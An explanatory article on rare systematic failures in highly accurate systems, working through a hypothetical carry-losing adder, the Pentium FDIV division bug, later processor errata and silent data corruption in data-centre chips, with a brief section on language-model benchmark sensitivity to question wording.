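# Rare systematic failures in systems with near-perfect accuracy

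## How can a system be almost always right and still fail predictably?

A rare systematic failure is an error that a system makes on a tiny share of its possible inputs, but makes every time it receives one of them. The system may be a processor circuit, an ordinary program or a neural network that learned its task from examples. Because such errors are rare, the system can pass extensive testing and score very close to 100% accuracy. But the errors follow a rule, so a user whose work happens to fit that rule encounters them repeatedly. The best-known case is the division bug in Intel's Pentium processor of the 1990s, which gave wrong quotients for a small, fixed set of operands.

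Engineers distinguish systematic failures from those caused by wear. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a *systematic failure* (2015) as one that "consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use". Anyone can reproduce it by applying the same conditions. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* takes the contrasting term, random hardware failure, from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. Such a failure occurs at a random time because the hardware has degraded. It affects one machine and not the one beside it, and replacing the worn part fixes it, whereas a design flaw is present in every copy and can be removed only by changing the design or the manufacturing or operating procedures.

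### What an accuracy figure refers to

How rare a failure is depends on what the possible inputs are and how often each occurs. The input space is the set of all inputs the system could receive. It contains 2^64 pairs for a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers, and every text short enough to process for a language model. The failure set is the part of the input space on which the system gives a wrong answer.

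Neither set involves probability. That comes in with a distribution, which assigns each input its chance of being the next to arrive. Testers draw their inputs from the test distribution, while actual use produces the operating distribution, and the two may differ a great deal. The failure rate under a stated distribution is the probability that an input from it leads to a wrong answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, write this as an integral. For a finite input space it is a sum over all inputs x:

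failure rate = Σ p(x) · f(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that x comes next, and f(x) is 1 if the system gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The system's design determines f but not p, which depends on whoever supplies the inputs. Accuracy is one minus the failure rate, so "99.99% accurate" is incomplete without the distribution the inputs came from. The same is true of nines, the usual shorthand for very high accuracy, in which three nines means 99.9% and five nines means 99.999%, a hundredfold fewer failures.

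Zhao and colleagues point out that ordinary accuracy testing of a classifier assumes that the test set represents the operating distribution. They add that this may well be false in practice, because developers usually collect balanced data, with many examples of every category, regardless of how often each occurs in use.

How much rare failures matter depends on which inputs they affect. A slice is a subgroup of inputs that share a describable property, such as photographs taken at night. If slices cover all the inputs without overlapping, the overall failure rate is the sum of each slice's failure rate multiplied by its share of the inputs. Suppose a system fails on every input in one slice, which makes up one input in a million, and is right on everything else. Its accuracy is 99.9999%. If use then shifts so that the slice makes up one input in a hundred, accuracy falls to 99%, even though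 the system hasn't changed.

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculates the effect of a change in usage on a toy program with an entry block and two branches, each ten lines long. Testing sends 99% of runs down one branch and 1% down the other, while operation splits them evenly. He assumes, among other things, that every line is equally likely to hold a fault and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its code runs. Under these assumptions, the change makes the worst-case bound on the failure rate about 17 times as large. He also shows field data from a commercial teleswitch whose reliability fell suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use, and suggests that the move from field trials to full operation might have been the cause.

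### An adder that loses long carries

A hypothetical circuit that adds two 32-bit binary numbers is small enough to work out exactly. It adds column by column, as in school arithmetic, from position 0 on the right to position 31 on the left. If both digits in a column are 1, the column generates a carry, whether or not it receives one from the right. If exactly one digit is 1, it propagates a carry, passing one on only if it receives one. If both digits are 0, it absorbs any carry it receives.

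Now give the circuit one flaw. When a carry has to pass through 23 or more propagating columns in a row, it enters the twenty-third and never comes out. All shorter journeys work. After a lost carry the next digit of the sum is wrong. (At the top of the adder that next digit is the overflow, which counts here as part of the answer.)

How often does this happen when the two numbers are random, with every bit a fair coin toss? A wrong sum needs one column that generates and then 23 that propagate, 24 columns in all. A column generates with probability 1/4, since both digits must be 1, and propagates with probability 1/2. A particular run of 24 columns therefore has the fatal pattern with probability

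1/4 × (1/2)^23 = 1/2^25.

The run can start at any position from 0 to 8, which gives nine possible runs. Adding their probabilities is valid because no two of the runs can happen together. Any two would overlap, and the column that starts the higher run would have to hold two 1s for that run and a single 1 for the lower one. So the failure rate is exactly 9/2^25, or about one in 3.7 million. Izsak and Pippenger (2008), in *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants*, use the same two facts to analyse carries in general. They trace the subject back to 1946, when Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann showed that the longest carry chain in adding two random n-bit numbers averages at most log₂ n + 1 columns. For 32 bits that bound is 6, far below 24.

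The adder is therefore about 99.99997% accurate on random additions. A tester who tried ten thousand of them would have a 99.7% chance of seeing no errors.

Subtracting a number from itself goes differently. Processors commonly subtract with the same circuit that adds. To compute x − y, they flip every bit of y, add the result (the complement of y) to x, and feed in an extra 1 as a carry at position 0. This works because y and its complement add up to a row of 32 ones, which is 2^32 − 1. The adder therefore produces x − y + 2^32, and the surplus 2^32 falls off the top. When y equals x, every column holds a digit and its opposite, so every column propagates. The 1 that enters at position 0 must pass through all 32 columns to turn the row of ones into zeros, and the faulty adder loses it in the twenty-third. For 5 − 5:

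```
x                   00000000 00000000 00000000 00000101
complement of x     11111111 11111111 11111111 11111010
correct result      00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000
faulty result       11111111 10000000 00000000 00000000
```

For all 4,294,967,296 possible values of x, the faulty result is always −8,388,608 when read as a signed number.

The damage goes beyond equal operands. If both numbers are below 512 and the first is the larger, the highest column in which they differ generates a carry, and every column above it propagates. That carry has at least 23 columns to cross, so the adder gets 7 − 3 wrong, though it gets 3 − 7 right. One circuit with one flaw therefore has very different failure rates, depending on where its work comes from:

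| Operation and operands | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Adding two random 32-bit numbers | 9/2^25, about 1 in 3.7 million |
| Subtracting two random 32-bit numbers | 13/2^25, about 1 in 2.6 million |
| Subtracting two random numbers below 512 | 50.1% |
| Subtracting any number from itself | 100% |

(The second row is higher than the first because the carry fed in at position 0 can itself meet 23 propagating columns, with probability 1/2^23.)

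Engineers have deliberately designed adders similar to this one. *Variable latency speculative addition* (2008) presents a design that is exponentially faster than traditional adders but gives wrong results "deterministically, for a very small fraction of input combinations". A second version detects the errors and takes extra time to correct them. Such a design is worthwhile only if long carry chains are as rare in real programs as in random numbers. In *A New Speculative Addition Architecture Suitable for Two's Complement Operations*, Cilardo tested this by recording the operands that four cryptographic workloads sent to the processor's adder. He found that long chains were "far from rare" and that the very long ones came mainly from subtraction and negative numbers.

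On two elliptic-curve workloads, an earlier 128-bit speculative adder took 8% longer overall than an ordinary one, although each of its clock cycles was shorter. Cilardo's timing formula implies that about 30% of additions needed the extra cycle for correction; with random operands, between 1 and 2% would have needed it. He also traces a small program that finds the greatest common divisor of 15 and 25 by repeated subtraction. The invented adder above would get five of the program's seven additions wrong.

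### Three separate questions

The adder fails on average once in 3.7 million random additions. A one-sentence rule about carries identifies the inputs on which it fails, even though there are about 4.9 trillion such pairs for plain addition. Ordinary users would hit the flaw almost at once, because programs routinely compare two numbers by subtracting one from the other, and the numbers are often equal.

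Knowing one of these answers is not enough to work out the others. A tester who ran ten billion random additions would have a good estimate of the adder's average failure rate, but would still have about 2,700 odd-looking failures to explain. Someone who had worked out the rule behind the failures would know exactly which additions fail, but could still be wrong about how often users enter them. Someone who wanted the adder to fail could use the rule to enter only those additions, raising the failure rate to 100%.

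Theorists use two standards of correctness. The average-case standard tolerates errors that are improbable under a stated distribution of inputs. *Average-Case Complexity* defines a heuristic algorithm with error probability at most δ as one that answers wrongly with probability at most δ on an input drawn from that distribution. The worst-case standard requires a right answer on every input, so it needs no distribution. The faulty adder meets the average-case standard for random additions, with δ = 9/2^25, but fails the worst-case standard. Writing about algorithm design in general, Roughgarden (2020) argues in *Distributional Analysis* that average-case analysis is useful where people understand the inputs in detail, but that for some problems it encourages "overfitting" a solution to one assumption about them. His warning also applies here.

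With language models, the choice of distribution is easy to overlook because the wording of the test questions is part of it. A benchmark normally words each question only one way. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested more than twenty models on several wordings of each question with the same meaning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, four models scored within 2.8 points of each other in ordinary accuracy, but the share of problems they solved under every wording differed by up to 11.1 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the benchmark's own wording and most of the rewordings gave opposite results on about 15% of questions for the median model. The position of the instruction within the prompt can matter even more. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that moving it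 changed the classification accuracy of small open models by tens of points.

Some of this variation might be chance, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. To test for that, Faghih and colleagues asked four models the same question repeatedly in one wording, and then in different wordings. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, changing the wording altered whether the answer was right more often than repeating the question did. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, rewording did so 17.2% of the time and repeating 6.6%. So a good part of the failures depends on the input and would recur with it, as the adder's do. The results show that failures can be systematic without showing up in the average. But these models were far from six nines on most of the tests, so it remains open how such failures behave in a nearly perfect system.

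### Why nobody tries every input

Trying every input would reveal all the failures, but this quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. It is just about conceivable for the 32-bit adder, whose 2^64 input pairs would take 585 years to check at a billion per second, or seven months with a thousand machines. Doubling the length of the numbers squares the number of pairs. Two 64-bit operands give 2^128 pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years.

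Kedem and Muntimadugu (2016), in *Mathematical Modeling of General Inaccurate Adders*, start from this same count and show how to avoid checking every pair. They study adders that may lose a carry but never produce a false one. With two further mild assumptions, the errors depend only on the carry chains, and a 64-bit adder has only 2,080 possible chains. The shortcut works because they know how the circuit fails. A tester who could see only inputs and outputs would have no grounds for letting one pair of numbers represent trillions of others.

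In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) made the general argument with a multiplier for 27-bit numbers in a machine at his university. Trying all 2^54 multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years, so the machine would perform practically none of them in its whole working life. Every product still had to be right, he argued, because nobody knows in advance which few the machine will have to compute, and because programmers want to write "the product" without thinking about particular numbers. Testing a sample of inputs cannot establish that every product is right, he wrote, because the sample may miss whole classes of "critical" multiplications.

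## How did the Pentium division bug get through testing?

Dijkstra feared that a test sample might miss a whole class of critical inputs, and in 1994 this happened with Intel's Pentium processor. The Pentium, on sale since 1993, used a faster method of division than its predecessor, the 486. For certain pairs of numbers, this method gave a wrong quotient, sometimes from the fifth significant digit onwards. People call the flaw the FDIV bug, after the instruction that divides floating-point numbers. A computer stores such a number as a string of digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation.

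Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found the bug while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2. In *Pentium FDIV flaw*, Nicely (2011) recalls noticing on 4 October 1994 that a Pentium and a 486 gave sums that differed by far more than rounding could explain. He traced the difference to one pair of primes, where the Pentium got 1/824633702441 wrong after the eighth digit. He first suspected his compiler, which had a bug of its own, and then the circuit board, and spent nearly three weeks ruling them out.

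Intel's support desk had no explanation after six days, so on 30 October Nicely emailed about a dozen people and magazines. By late November the story was on CNN. Intel's engineers had already found the bug in May or June, and a corrected version of the chip was on its way. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed them. On 20 December it agreed to replace every flawed chip, and the following month it announced a $475 million charge.

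### Division in base 4

In school long division, each step picks a digit of the quotient, subtracts that digit times the divisor from the remainder, and multiplies what is left by ten. The Pentium does the same in base 4, which yields two bits of the quotient per step, but it uses the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 instead of the usual 0 to 3. If one digit is slightly too large, a negative digit in the next place can correct for it, just as 29 can be written as three tens minus one. Engineers call this method radix-4 SRT division, after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s.

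Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, sets out the procedure. The exponents play no part in the bug, so both numbers can be scaled to lie between 1 and 2. Call the divisor d, the remainder at step k p_k, and the digit chosen there q_k. The dividend is the first remainder. Each step computes

p_(k+1) = 4 × (p_k − q_k × d),

and the quotient is q_0 + q_1/4 + q_2/16 and so on.

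The method works as long as the remainder stays between −8/3 and 8/3 times the divisor, because the digits still to be chosen can account for at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3 times the divisor in either direction. From any remainder in this range, at least one digit keeps the next remainder in range, and often two do. For example, if the remainder is 1.5 times the divisor, choosing 1 makes the next remainder 2 times the divisor and choosing 2 makes it −2 times the divisor, both in range.

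Because of this slack, the chip can choose its digits from rough values. It rounds the remainder down to a multiple of 1/8 and the divisor down to a multiple of 1/16, then looks up the digit in a table. The table has 128 rows for the remainder and 16 columns for the divisor, 2,048 entries in all. Many of these are for remainders beyond the limit, which should never occur, and Intel's designers filled them with 0. Five entries just inside the limit also held 0 when they should have held 2.

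When the remainder is near its upper limit, the only correct quotient digit is 2. If the remainder is 8/3 of the divisor, subtracting twice the divisor leaves 2/3, and multiplying by four brings it back to 8/3. If the chip uses 0 instead, it subtracts nothing, and the next remainder is more than ten times the divisor. The extra digits sometimes give the method a choice between two correct digits, but they don't let it recover from a wrong one. Edelman warns against the common belief that they do.

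### Dividing 4195835 by 3145727

The most famous failing division came from Tim Coe, a chip designer at Vitesse Semiconductor who did not own a Pentium. Andreas Kaiser, a programmer in Germany, had computed about 25 billion reciprocals on his Pentium and posted the 23 numbers that failed. Coe (1995) describes in *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug* how he wrote some of them out in binary, saw a pattern, and worked out from it how the divider must operate. His model predicted that 4195835/3145727 would fail unusually early in the calculation and so give an unusually large error. He confirmed this on a Pentium at a computer store.

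Scaled to lie between 1 and 2, the dividend is 1.000365 and the divisor 1.4999995. The remainder therefore has to stay between about −4 and 4. Coe prints the steps in base 4; in decimal they are:

| Step | Remainder | Correct digit | Flawed Pentium's digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0004 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.9985 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.9942 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.9766 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.9065 | −1 | −1 |
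| 6 | −1.6259 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.5036 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | 3.9857 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.9427 | 2 | 0 |

With the correct digit at step 9, the next remainder is 3.7709. The flawed chip subtracts nothing and gets 15.7709. Its circuitry can represent remainders only from −8 to 8, so this number wraps around to 15.7709 − 16 = −0.2291. That happens to lie within the permitted range, so the division continues normally from a remainder that is 16 too small.

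By then the chip has multiplied by four nine times, so a loss of 16 corresponds to 16/4^9, or 1/2^14, of the scaled dividend. Undoing the scaling multiplies this by 2^22, which makes the dividend 256 too small. The Pentium in effect divides 4195579 by 3145727 and returns 1.33373907 instead of 1.33382045. *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*, MathWorks' reprint of a 1995 article by its co-founder Cleve Moler, suggests that the best description of the error is "about 61 parts per million". Edelman proves that no division can reach a bad entry before the ninth step, so errors cannot get much larger than this one.

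### Why the bad entries are so hard to reach

According to *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (1995), by the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, a division takes 34 steps. If every step were equally likely to land on any of the 2,048 table entries, about 8% of divisions would hit one of the five bad entries. For random numbers, the actual rate is one in 9 billion.

The difference comes largely from how the chip stores the remainder. Waiting for a carry to travel the length of a number is slow, so the Pentium uses a carry-save adder, which keeps the carries in a separate number. The remainder is then the sum of two numbers, which the chip never fully adds up during the division. To look up a digit, it rounds each one down to a multiple of 1/8 and adds the results. Each rounding can lose almost 1/8. When the losses total more than 1/8, the lookup can land one entry too low. The designers knew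 this and meant the table to allow for it.

In the worked example, the bad entry for the divisor covers remainders from 3.875 to 4. The remainder at step 8, 3.9857, was already in that range, but each cut had lost nearly 1/8, so the chip read the entry below, which correctly held a 2. At step 9 the cuts lost less, and the chip read the bad entry.

Edelman proves that every failure has to happen this way. He calls the entry just below the bad one the foothold. A remainder that follows a digit of 0 or 1 is always too small to reach the foothold, and one that follows a 2 is never larger than the remainder before it. The only route to the bad entry starts with a digit of −2 or −1, with both cuts losing almost as much as they can. The division then goes to the foothold and, on the next step, to the bad entry. If it stays on the foothold for a second step, it never reaches the bad entry.

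The cuts lose that much only if both stored numbers have a run of 1s just below the point where the chip cuts them. These runs build up over several steps, and only if the divisor has 1s in the right places. Coe and Tang (1995) prove in *It takes six ones to reach a flaw* that bits 5 to 10 after the divisor's binary point must all be 1. The four bits before them must be 0001, 0100, 0111, 1010 or 1101, one pattern for each of the five columns with a bad entry. That leaves 5 of the 1,024 possible patterns for the first ten bits, or about 0.5% of divisors. All the failures involve these divisors, so about one in 44 million random divisions by them fails.

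The failures are concentrated even within that 0.5%. The newsgroup post *Glaring FDIV bug in Pentium!* (Coe, 1994) reports that more than 95% of them involve divisors very slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or below one of these numbers multiplied or divided by a power of two. Only about one divisor in 47,000 falls within Coe's limits for being that close, and roughly one division in 200,000 by such a divisor goes wrong. The whole numbers themselves are safe because they lack the long run of binary 1s found in numbers just below them, such as 2.9999999. In binary, 3 is 1.1 (times two).

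### Failure rates for different inputs

A number slightly below a small whole number is rare among random strings of bits but common in calculations, where rounding often produces one. To test how much this matters, Pratt started one experiment with a database that held only the number 1. His program kept adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing numbers from the database at random and storing the results. In a typical run, the first 50 million divisions included 12 errors, or one every few minutes. That is about 2,000 times the rate for random operands. Much later, the program combined two numbers derived from earlier errors, which led to some 1,700 more wrong results without any new division error.

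In another experiment, Pratt divided pairs of "bruised" integers, his term for whole numbers with a millionth subtracted. With whole numbers from 1 to 100, about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. For 4.999999/14.999999, the Pentium returned 0.333329, but the correct answer is 0.33333329. *Pentium Crosses the Great Divide* (Valdes, 1995) reports that with whole numbers up to 1,000, Pratt found 627 errors in a million divisions.

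The failure set was the same in all of these cases:

| Operands | Divisions per error |
|---|---|
| Random double-precision numbers (Pratt) | 9 billion |
| 1 divided by a random whole number (Kaiser's test) | 1.1 billion |
| Random calculations that start from 1 (Pratt) | 4 million |
| Divisors just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 (Coe) | 200,000 |
| Whole numbers up to 1,000, less a millionth (Pratt) | 1,600 |
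| Whole numbers up to 100, less a millionth (Pratt) | 400, counting only errors of a millionth or more |
| 4195835/3145727 | 1 |

### Did it matter?

Intel published its own estimate at the end of November 1994. It assumed that all bit patterns were equally likely and that a typical spreadsheet user performed 1,000 divisions a day, and concluded that such a user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. (One in 9 billion would make it closer to 25,000.)

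IBM replied on 12 December and stopped shipping Pentium computers. IBM Research (1994) objected that the numbers in a spreadsheet are far from random. Most decimal fractions have no exact binary form, so a computer that works out 4.1 − 1.1 gets a number just below 3, which is one of the divisors that can trigger the error. IBM simulated this kind of arithmetic and estimated that one divisor in 1,000 was at risk. It assumed that one dividend in 100,000 would then trigger the error, or one error per 100 million divisions. IBM also assumed that a user recalculated for 15 minutes a day at about 5,000 divisions a second, which gave one error every 24 days.

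The two estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000. A factor of 90 comes from the choice of inputs, and the rest comes from the number of divisions per day, which IBM put at 4.2 million and Intel at 1,000. IBM's number of divisions is the weakest part of its argument. Gwennap (1994), in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, points out that a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions each time it recalculates. Because the bug is systematic, repeating a division that came out right adds no risk. To reach IBM's figure, a user would need to divide millions of different numbers every day. Gwennap also mentions that IBM sold a competing processor.

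But he thought the bug could harm some users. An engineering program might perform 100 million divisions a day. Even at Intel's rate, it would get a wrong quotient about once every three months, with no warning from the chip.

In *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff, who studies old chips under a microscope, mostly agrees with Intel about the harm the bug caused. As far as he can tell, Nicely was the only person who ever noticed it in real work. He finds the inputs chosen by IBM and Pratt contrived, and argues that people who start from numbers already off by a millionth can't care much about accuracy. That last argument goes too far, because in Pratt's example the missing millionths change the quotient by about 0.00000004, and the Pentium's error is about a hundred times larger.

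Still, Nicely, who also thought Intel closer to the truth than IBM, notes that about a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without reporting the problem. His workplace kept two flawed machines in public use for five years, and nobody claimed the reward it offered for finding an error caused by the bug in ordinary work. *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug*, by the makers of the mathematical software Mathematica, reports that their large collection of routine tests never triggered the bug naturally.

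This is better evidence that the bug did little harm than that it was rare. According to Gwennap, more than 80% of the errors lie beyond the sixth digit, where a typical spreadsheet user would not see them. Nicely found his error because he was comparing the results of the same sums on different machines.

### How the table came to be wrong

Intel blamed the bug on a script that left out a few entries when it transferred the table to the chip's circuitry. Its engineers said they had generated the table correctly.

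Shirriff doubts this. He photographed the silicon of a flawed Pentium and reconstructed the whole table from the pattern of transistors. He found 16 missing entries, one in each column, though a division can reach only five of them. All 16 lie along the table's upper edge, which suggests a mistake in the mathematics. Because a lookup can land one entry too low, the designers had to move some of the boundaries between digits down by 1/8. The upper edge should have stayed where it was, since a lookup can also land in the right place, but in the Pentium's table it was lowered too. A faulty copy would be unlikely to lose exactly the entries between the correct edge and the lowered one.

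Pratt had raised the same suspicion in 1995, without having seen inside the chip. Shirriff guesses that Intel's engineers generated the table with a program they called a script, and that this program contained the wrong boundary. His measurements establish what the table contained, but not how it was generated.

Another explanation is a faulty proof. Robert Colwell, an architect of the Pentium's successor, wrote in a memoir that managers had pressed the engineers to shrink a table inherited from the 486. The engineers then "proved" that a smaller one would work, and the testers trusted them. Shirriff rejects this account because the 486 had no such table, and because the Pentium's circuit had eight unused rows that anyone trying to save space would have removed. *The Pentium Problem* mentions a simpler version that was also circulating, in which someone had wrongly proved that the missing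 entries would never be needed. Shirriff's objections don't apply to that version, which would be consistent with a boundary drawn in the wrong place.

By luck, the mistake caused far fewer errors than it might have. Shirriff estimates that 16 missing entries would normally make about one division in 1,000 wrong. But where two digits were acceptable, the designers had always put the larger one in the table. This keeps remainders away from the edge, and without the carry-save adder no division would have reached a missing entry.

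Intel corrected the chip by putting a 2 in the missing entries and in every unused entry above the edge. The circuit no longer had to reproduce a jagged edge, so it needed only 74 rows instead of 112.

### Why the tests missed it

The bug affected one in 9 billion random divisions, so a tester who divided random numbers would have needed billions of attempts to have a good chance of seeing it. Shirriff remarks that Intel would have caught the bug before the chip went on sale if errors had been more common, and that no customer would have noticed it if they had been much rarer.

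The Pentium also had a built-in test for this table. A small circuit stepped through the table's inputs and computed a checksum of the outputs, which Shirriff says would give 99.99% confidence that the table was working as expected. But the test was meant to catch manufacturing defects, so it compared the table with the values the designers intended, which were wrong.

Since trying every input is impossible, a more careful tester might try to exercise every part of the design at least once. Pratt argues that the Pentium shows the weakness of this approach. Designers won't try to test a table entry that they believe no division can reach, so if they are wrong about an entry, the tests will miss it. Pratt thinks random tests have a better chance of finding such errors because they don't depend on what the designers believe. That chance was still tiny in this case. Edelman thinks a tester could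 have caught the bug by choosing operands close to the table's boundaries, as a program by the numerical analyst William Kahan does.

Pratt's other lesson is that checking a proof by hand has "negative value", because people who have worked through every detail of an algorithm on paper feel sure that it is right and then see little reason to have a computer check the proof as well. Whether this happened at Intel depends on which account of the table is true. If someone had "proved" the entries unreachable, both of Pratt's lessons apply directly. If a script lost them, the designers knew that the entries were needed and could have found the mistake by comparing the table on the chip with the one they had generated.

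## Which conditions trigger the bugs found in later processors?

The Pentium division bug was unusual for its publicity and its simple trigger, one instruction and two numbers. But design errors that escape testing are normal. In 2007 the computer scientist Smruti Sarangi wrote that manufacturers discover tens or even hundreds of them in almost every modern processor after shipping it. The manufacturer then publishes an erratum that explains what triggers the defect, what goes wrong and, if possible, how to avoid it.

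### What the published errata have in common

The *RemembERR* database covers the errata that Intel published for its Core processors, and AMD for its own, between 2008 and 2022. Many of the 2,563 entries described the same bug. Intel's 2,057 entries contained 743 distinct errata and AMD's 506 contained 385, for a total of 1,128. Some bugs lasted through 11 generations of processors. Two researchers separately labelled each erratum by its triggers (the events that provoke it), its context (the mode the processor must be in) and its effects, then settled their disagreements over seven rounds of discussion.

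The study found that 49% of the errata need at least two different types of trigger. All of an erratum's triggers must occur to cause the bug, but a tester can detect it by noticing any one of its effects. The most frequent triggers are writes to configuration registers, changes of power state, and power throttling, in which the processor slows down to use less power. More than two-thirds of the errata occur inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one, or need System Management Mode, which is normally reserved for the machine's built-in firmware.

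AMD's erratum 1386 shows how specific the triggering conditions can be. It affects XSAVES, an instruction that operating systems use to store a program's registers before switching to another program. According to AMD (2023), XSAVES may fail to save one group of registers if the last restore set them to their initial value, they hold that value when XSAVES runs, the storage area contains something else, and a related control register has changed since the restore. The program may then find an old value in a register that should hold zero.

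Suppose, for illustration, that each of four conditions holds independently in one out of 100 random tests. All four then hold together in one test out of 100 million. But someone who knows the combination can set it up directly. *XSAVES Instruction May Fail to Save XMM Registers*, by Ormandy, describes a method that reliably reproduces erratum 1386. *ISAAC* (2025), which proposes a faster way of testing processors, states that for shipped bugs in general, a test for a known bug is fairly easy to write, but the deepest unknown bugs appear only after rare combinations of events or very long sequences of operations.

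Random testing samples only the conditions that the tester chose to vary, which is a worse problem than the low odds of hitting a rare bug. If a tester feeds billions of random instructions to a processor that stays at one power level and in one mode, the test cannot find a bug that needs a change of power state, however long it runs.

The 49% figure reflects how many types of trigger a bug needs, not how rare each one is, so the other half may still be hard to find. The Pentium bug needed only one type, a division, but random tests were very unlikely to find it. The database includes only bugs that somebody found and a manufacturer published, so it probably underrepresents those with the rarest triggers.

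### Heat, forbidden instructions and elapsed time

Some early copies of Intel's 386 processor, from the 1980s, got certain 32-bit multiplications wrong, but only at some combinations of temperature, voltage and clock frequency. In a newsgroup post, *80386 Multiply*, Johnson (1987) quotes an Intel marketing manager who blamed the chip's layout. The logic was correct, but the engineers had left too little electrical margin for the worst-case pattern of bits. Intel's simulations missed the problem, and a later programme of stress tests found it.

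Because the margin was only slightly too small, some chips failed and others of the same design did not. According to a collector who posts as frag_ (2019, *Double-Sigma or not*), Intel began testing individual chips for the fault in early 1987, and marked some with a double sigma and others "16 bit s/w only". Microsoft later built a check into Windows. PCjs Machines (2015) reports that it consisted of one multiplication, 129 × 68,657,152, and that Windows warned owners whose chips got it wrong. This test is weak because a chip that passes when cool may still fail when warm.

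Ralf Brown, another contributor to Johnson's thread, had a similar fault in his 286, an 8 MHz chip running at almost 10 MHz. After about six months, it began losing carries in multiplications that produced a long chain of them, much like the invented adder. It computed 160 × 15 as 352 instead of 2,400. At first, turning up the air conditioning fixed the problem.

The Pentium's F00F bug, which became public in 1997, occurs at any temperature when the processor tries to run a certain invalid instruction. The bug is named after the instruction's first two bytes, F0 0F in hexadecimal. The instruction tells the processor to compare and exchange eight bytes of memory while keeping other processors from accessing them, but it specifies a register where the memory address should be. The processor should reject the instruction but instead freezes until someone resets the machine. Eight of the 2^32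 possible four-byte codes have this effect, or about one in 537 million. Compilers have no reason to produce any of them, so people running ordinary software were very unlikely to encounter the bug. But anyone with permission to run a program on a shared machine could freeze it.

Time since the last reset, rather than any particular instruction, triggers erratum 1474 in AMD's EPYC 7002 server processors, code-named Rome. After about 1,044 days, a core that has entered a deep sleep state fails to wake. AMD advises customers to reboot before then or disable the sleep state, and plans no fix. AMD issued its first public list of errata for these chips in September 2019 and added this one in April 2023. Testing more machines at once would not have helped, because a thousand machines running for a week accumulate 7,000 days of operation but none gets past day seven. A tester would have had to wait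 nearly three years or simulate the passage of time, and would have had no reason to do either without suspecting that time mattered.

### Running two forms of one program

In August 2023, Google's engineers found a fault in several recent Intel processors that involved a redundant prefix. A prefix is a byte in front of an instruction that changes how it works, and Intel's processors usually ignore a prefix that doesn't apply. The REX prefix supplies extra bits for naming registers. The instruction `rep movsb`, which copies a block of memory, doesn't name any registers, so the extra bits should make no difference.

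They did make a difference on processors with a newer feature that speeds up short copies. Ormandy (2023), in *The Reptar CPU Vulnerability*, describes programs that jumped to unexpected places or ignored jumps they should have made. When several cores triggered the bug together, the processor reported an internal error and halted, even if the program ran without special privileges in a virtual machine. Ormandy suspects that the bug also needs something to interrupt the copy. Gomez Iglesias (2023), in Intel's notice *CVE-2023-23583*, likewise mentions "certain microarchitectural conditions", and warns that in limited cases a program might gain privileges it should not have. Intel released an update to the processors' microcode, their internal control program.

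The bug was found with a test that Ormandy calls Oracle Serialization. A generator writes a random program and a second version that should do exactly the same thing. The processor runs both, and the tester compares the final states. If they differ, the processor made a mistake running at least one of the versions. For this bug, adding redundant prefixes to a fast copy seemed to make the results unpredictable.

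With this method, testers don't need to know what a random program should compute. They can do without an oracle, or source of correct answers, which for a processor would normally be a slow simulator that may have errors of its own. But two forms of a program can give the same wrong answer. On a flawed Pentium, two forms that both used the division instruction would have produced the same wrong quotient. To expose the bug, one of them would have had to find the quotient another way, such as by repeated subtraction.

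### Defects in single chips

Every copy of a chip has the same design errors, even if only some copies show the effects, as with the 386. Manufacturing can also leave a defect in one chip but not another. If the defective chip returns wrong results without crashing or reporting an error, engineers call the problem silent data corruption.

These defects don't fit neatly into the usual division between systematic failures and random hardware failures. Replacing the chip fixes them, as it does failures caused by wear. But Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, found that a defective chip in Google's data centres produces errors repeatedly, though not on every run of the same program, because its internal state, voltage and temperature vary. Some defects appear only after months of use.

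Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 chips in every million are defective despite passing the manufacturer's tests. The industry expects no more than 100 to 500. About 1,000 in every million corrupt data silently. Across 11 computing platforms, this rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, with no material improvement in newer generations. Mitra and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because their tests miss some defective chips. Meta (2025) also reports an overall rate of about one fault per thousand devices in its own data centres.

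A chip with such a defect still gets nearly everything right. The median faulty processor in Google's tests produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. Mitra and colleagues consider this frequent because radiation causes errors much less often. Short tests can still miss errors this infrequent. On one widely used type of server, testing before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually identified. When Google sent selected chips back to their makers for analysis, they could not reproduce the fault in 36% of cases.

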